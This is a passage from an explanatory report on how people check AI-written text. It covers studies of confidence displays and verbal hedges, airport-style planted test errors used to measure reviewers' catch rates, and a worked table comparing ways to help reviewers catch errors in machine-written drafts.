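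Showing people more detail about an AI's confidence doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. Participants saw either no confidence information or confidence information for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. Showing uncertainty for each step made them do fewer web searches and open fewer links, which means a lower *s* in the formula. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

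The researchers deliberately left the model's confidence unadjusted, although it tended to be overconfident when wrong, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-calibrated display would do. It does suggest that people may treat a confidence display as a substitute for looking things up, which would be sensible if the display is reliable but harmful if it isn't.

Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions if the same cases are hard for both the person and the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which users sensibly accepted more high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions because they also struggled with the low-confidence cases. Here *s* and *n* improved, but *r* was the obstacle. An expert with better evidence, such as a patient's history, should benefit more.

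Results for verbal hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", are mixed. The same article reports that hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate, while Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges increased accuracy. Verbal hedges also have the same limitation as percentages.

### Planted test errors in routine work

Many airports already plant errors in everyday work, using software that inserts stored images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them and no feedback on how well they do. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require such systems.

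The software also records each screener's catch rate. At the European airport in the study, screeners detected 88% of the inserted images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The fictional weapons also make threats seem more common. People who rarely encounter a target become less inclined to report one, and frequent test images counteract this. In terms of the four steps, the tests should mainly raise *n* for screeners, who already look at every bag. They could also raise *s* for a doctor who tends to approve drafts without opening the chart. The tests will probably cause more false alarms too, since people who expect more threats are likely to stop more harmless bags.

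Test errors have to look like real ones. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the airport's test images, they said about 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. If screeners recognise some fictional weapons by their flaws, the 88% overstates how many real weapons they would find. They might also learn to look for the flaws instead of weapons.

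Published trials of this method in routine work with AI-written text are hard to find. Biro and colleagues planted errors only in replies to invented patients. In a working clinic, software could change a dose in a few drafts, record whether the doctor corrects it, and restore the right dose before the message goes out. If the software failed to restore it, the wrong dose could reach a patient. Airports don't face this risk because the fictional gun exists only on the screen.

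Suppose 1% of a clinic's drafts contain a real error and the software plants one in another 4%. Doctors then encounter errors five times as often. If missing an error loses the doctor an hour and a check catches 70% of errors, the longest check worth making rises from 25 seconds to about two minutes. This assumes that missing a planted error loses the doctor as much time as missing a real one. The retraining rule at airports imposes this kind of penalty.

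Measuring one doctor's catch rate would be slow, because a doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day would see only about 50 planted errors in three months. If the doctor caught 20 of them, the estimate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. Ten doctors together would see that many in little more than a week, so a clinic could measure its staff's overall catch rate much sooner.

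### Two changes compared

The following illustrative comparison applies two changes to the earlier example of 1,000 machine-written texts, 50 of which contain one error each.

The first change puts relevant passages beside each draft. Readers consult the evidence more often, so *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but they notice fewer omissions than they would with the full source, so *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The second change asks readers to spend a minute noting the key facts they expect before they open the draft. This raises *n* from 0.8 to 0.9 and *s* from 0.5 to 0.6. The chance of resolving a conflict correctly, *r*, stays at 0.8 under both changes.

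The numbers of spoiled texts are also assumptions. They rise with each change because the experiments above suggest that showing passages and having people judge first both lead people to reject somewhat more correct output. Readers take 46 seconds to consult the full source and 33 to consult passages, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and they consult the evidence equally often for correct and wrong texts.

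| | a × s × n × r | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct texts spoiled, of 950 | Texts still wrong | Checking time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.29 | 14 | 5 | 41 | 23 seconds |
| Passages | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.46 | 23 | 10 | 37 | 30 seconds |
| Judging first | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.39 | 19 | 10 | 41 | 88 seconds |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52 | 26 | 15 | 39 | 90 seconds |

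Checkers catch more errors with the passages than by judging first because the passages mainly affect *s*, the weakest step in this example. When checkers judge first, they catch five more errors than in the original arrangement but also make five more correct texts wrong, so the same number of texts end up wrong after nearly four times as much checking.

Using both changes gives the highest catch rate but leaves two more texts wrong than using the passages alone. It could still be the better choice if the additional errors it catches are dangerous and the errors it introduces are trivial. The ranking also depends on the assumptions. If readers using both changes spoiled 12 correct texts instead of 15, they would leave 36 texts wrong, one fewer than with the passages alone, but would spend three times as long checking.
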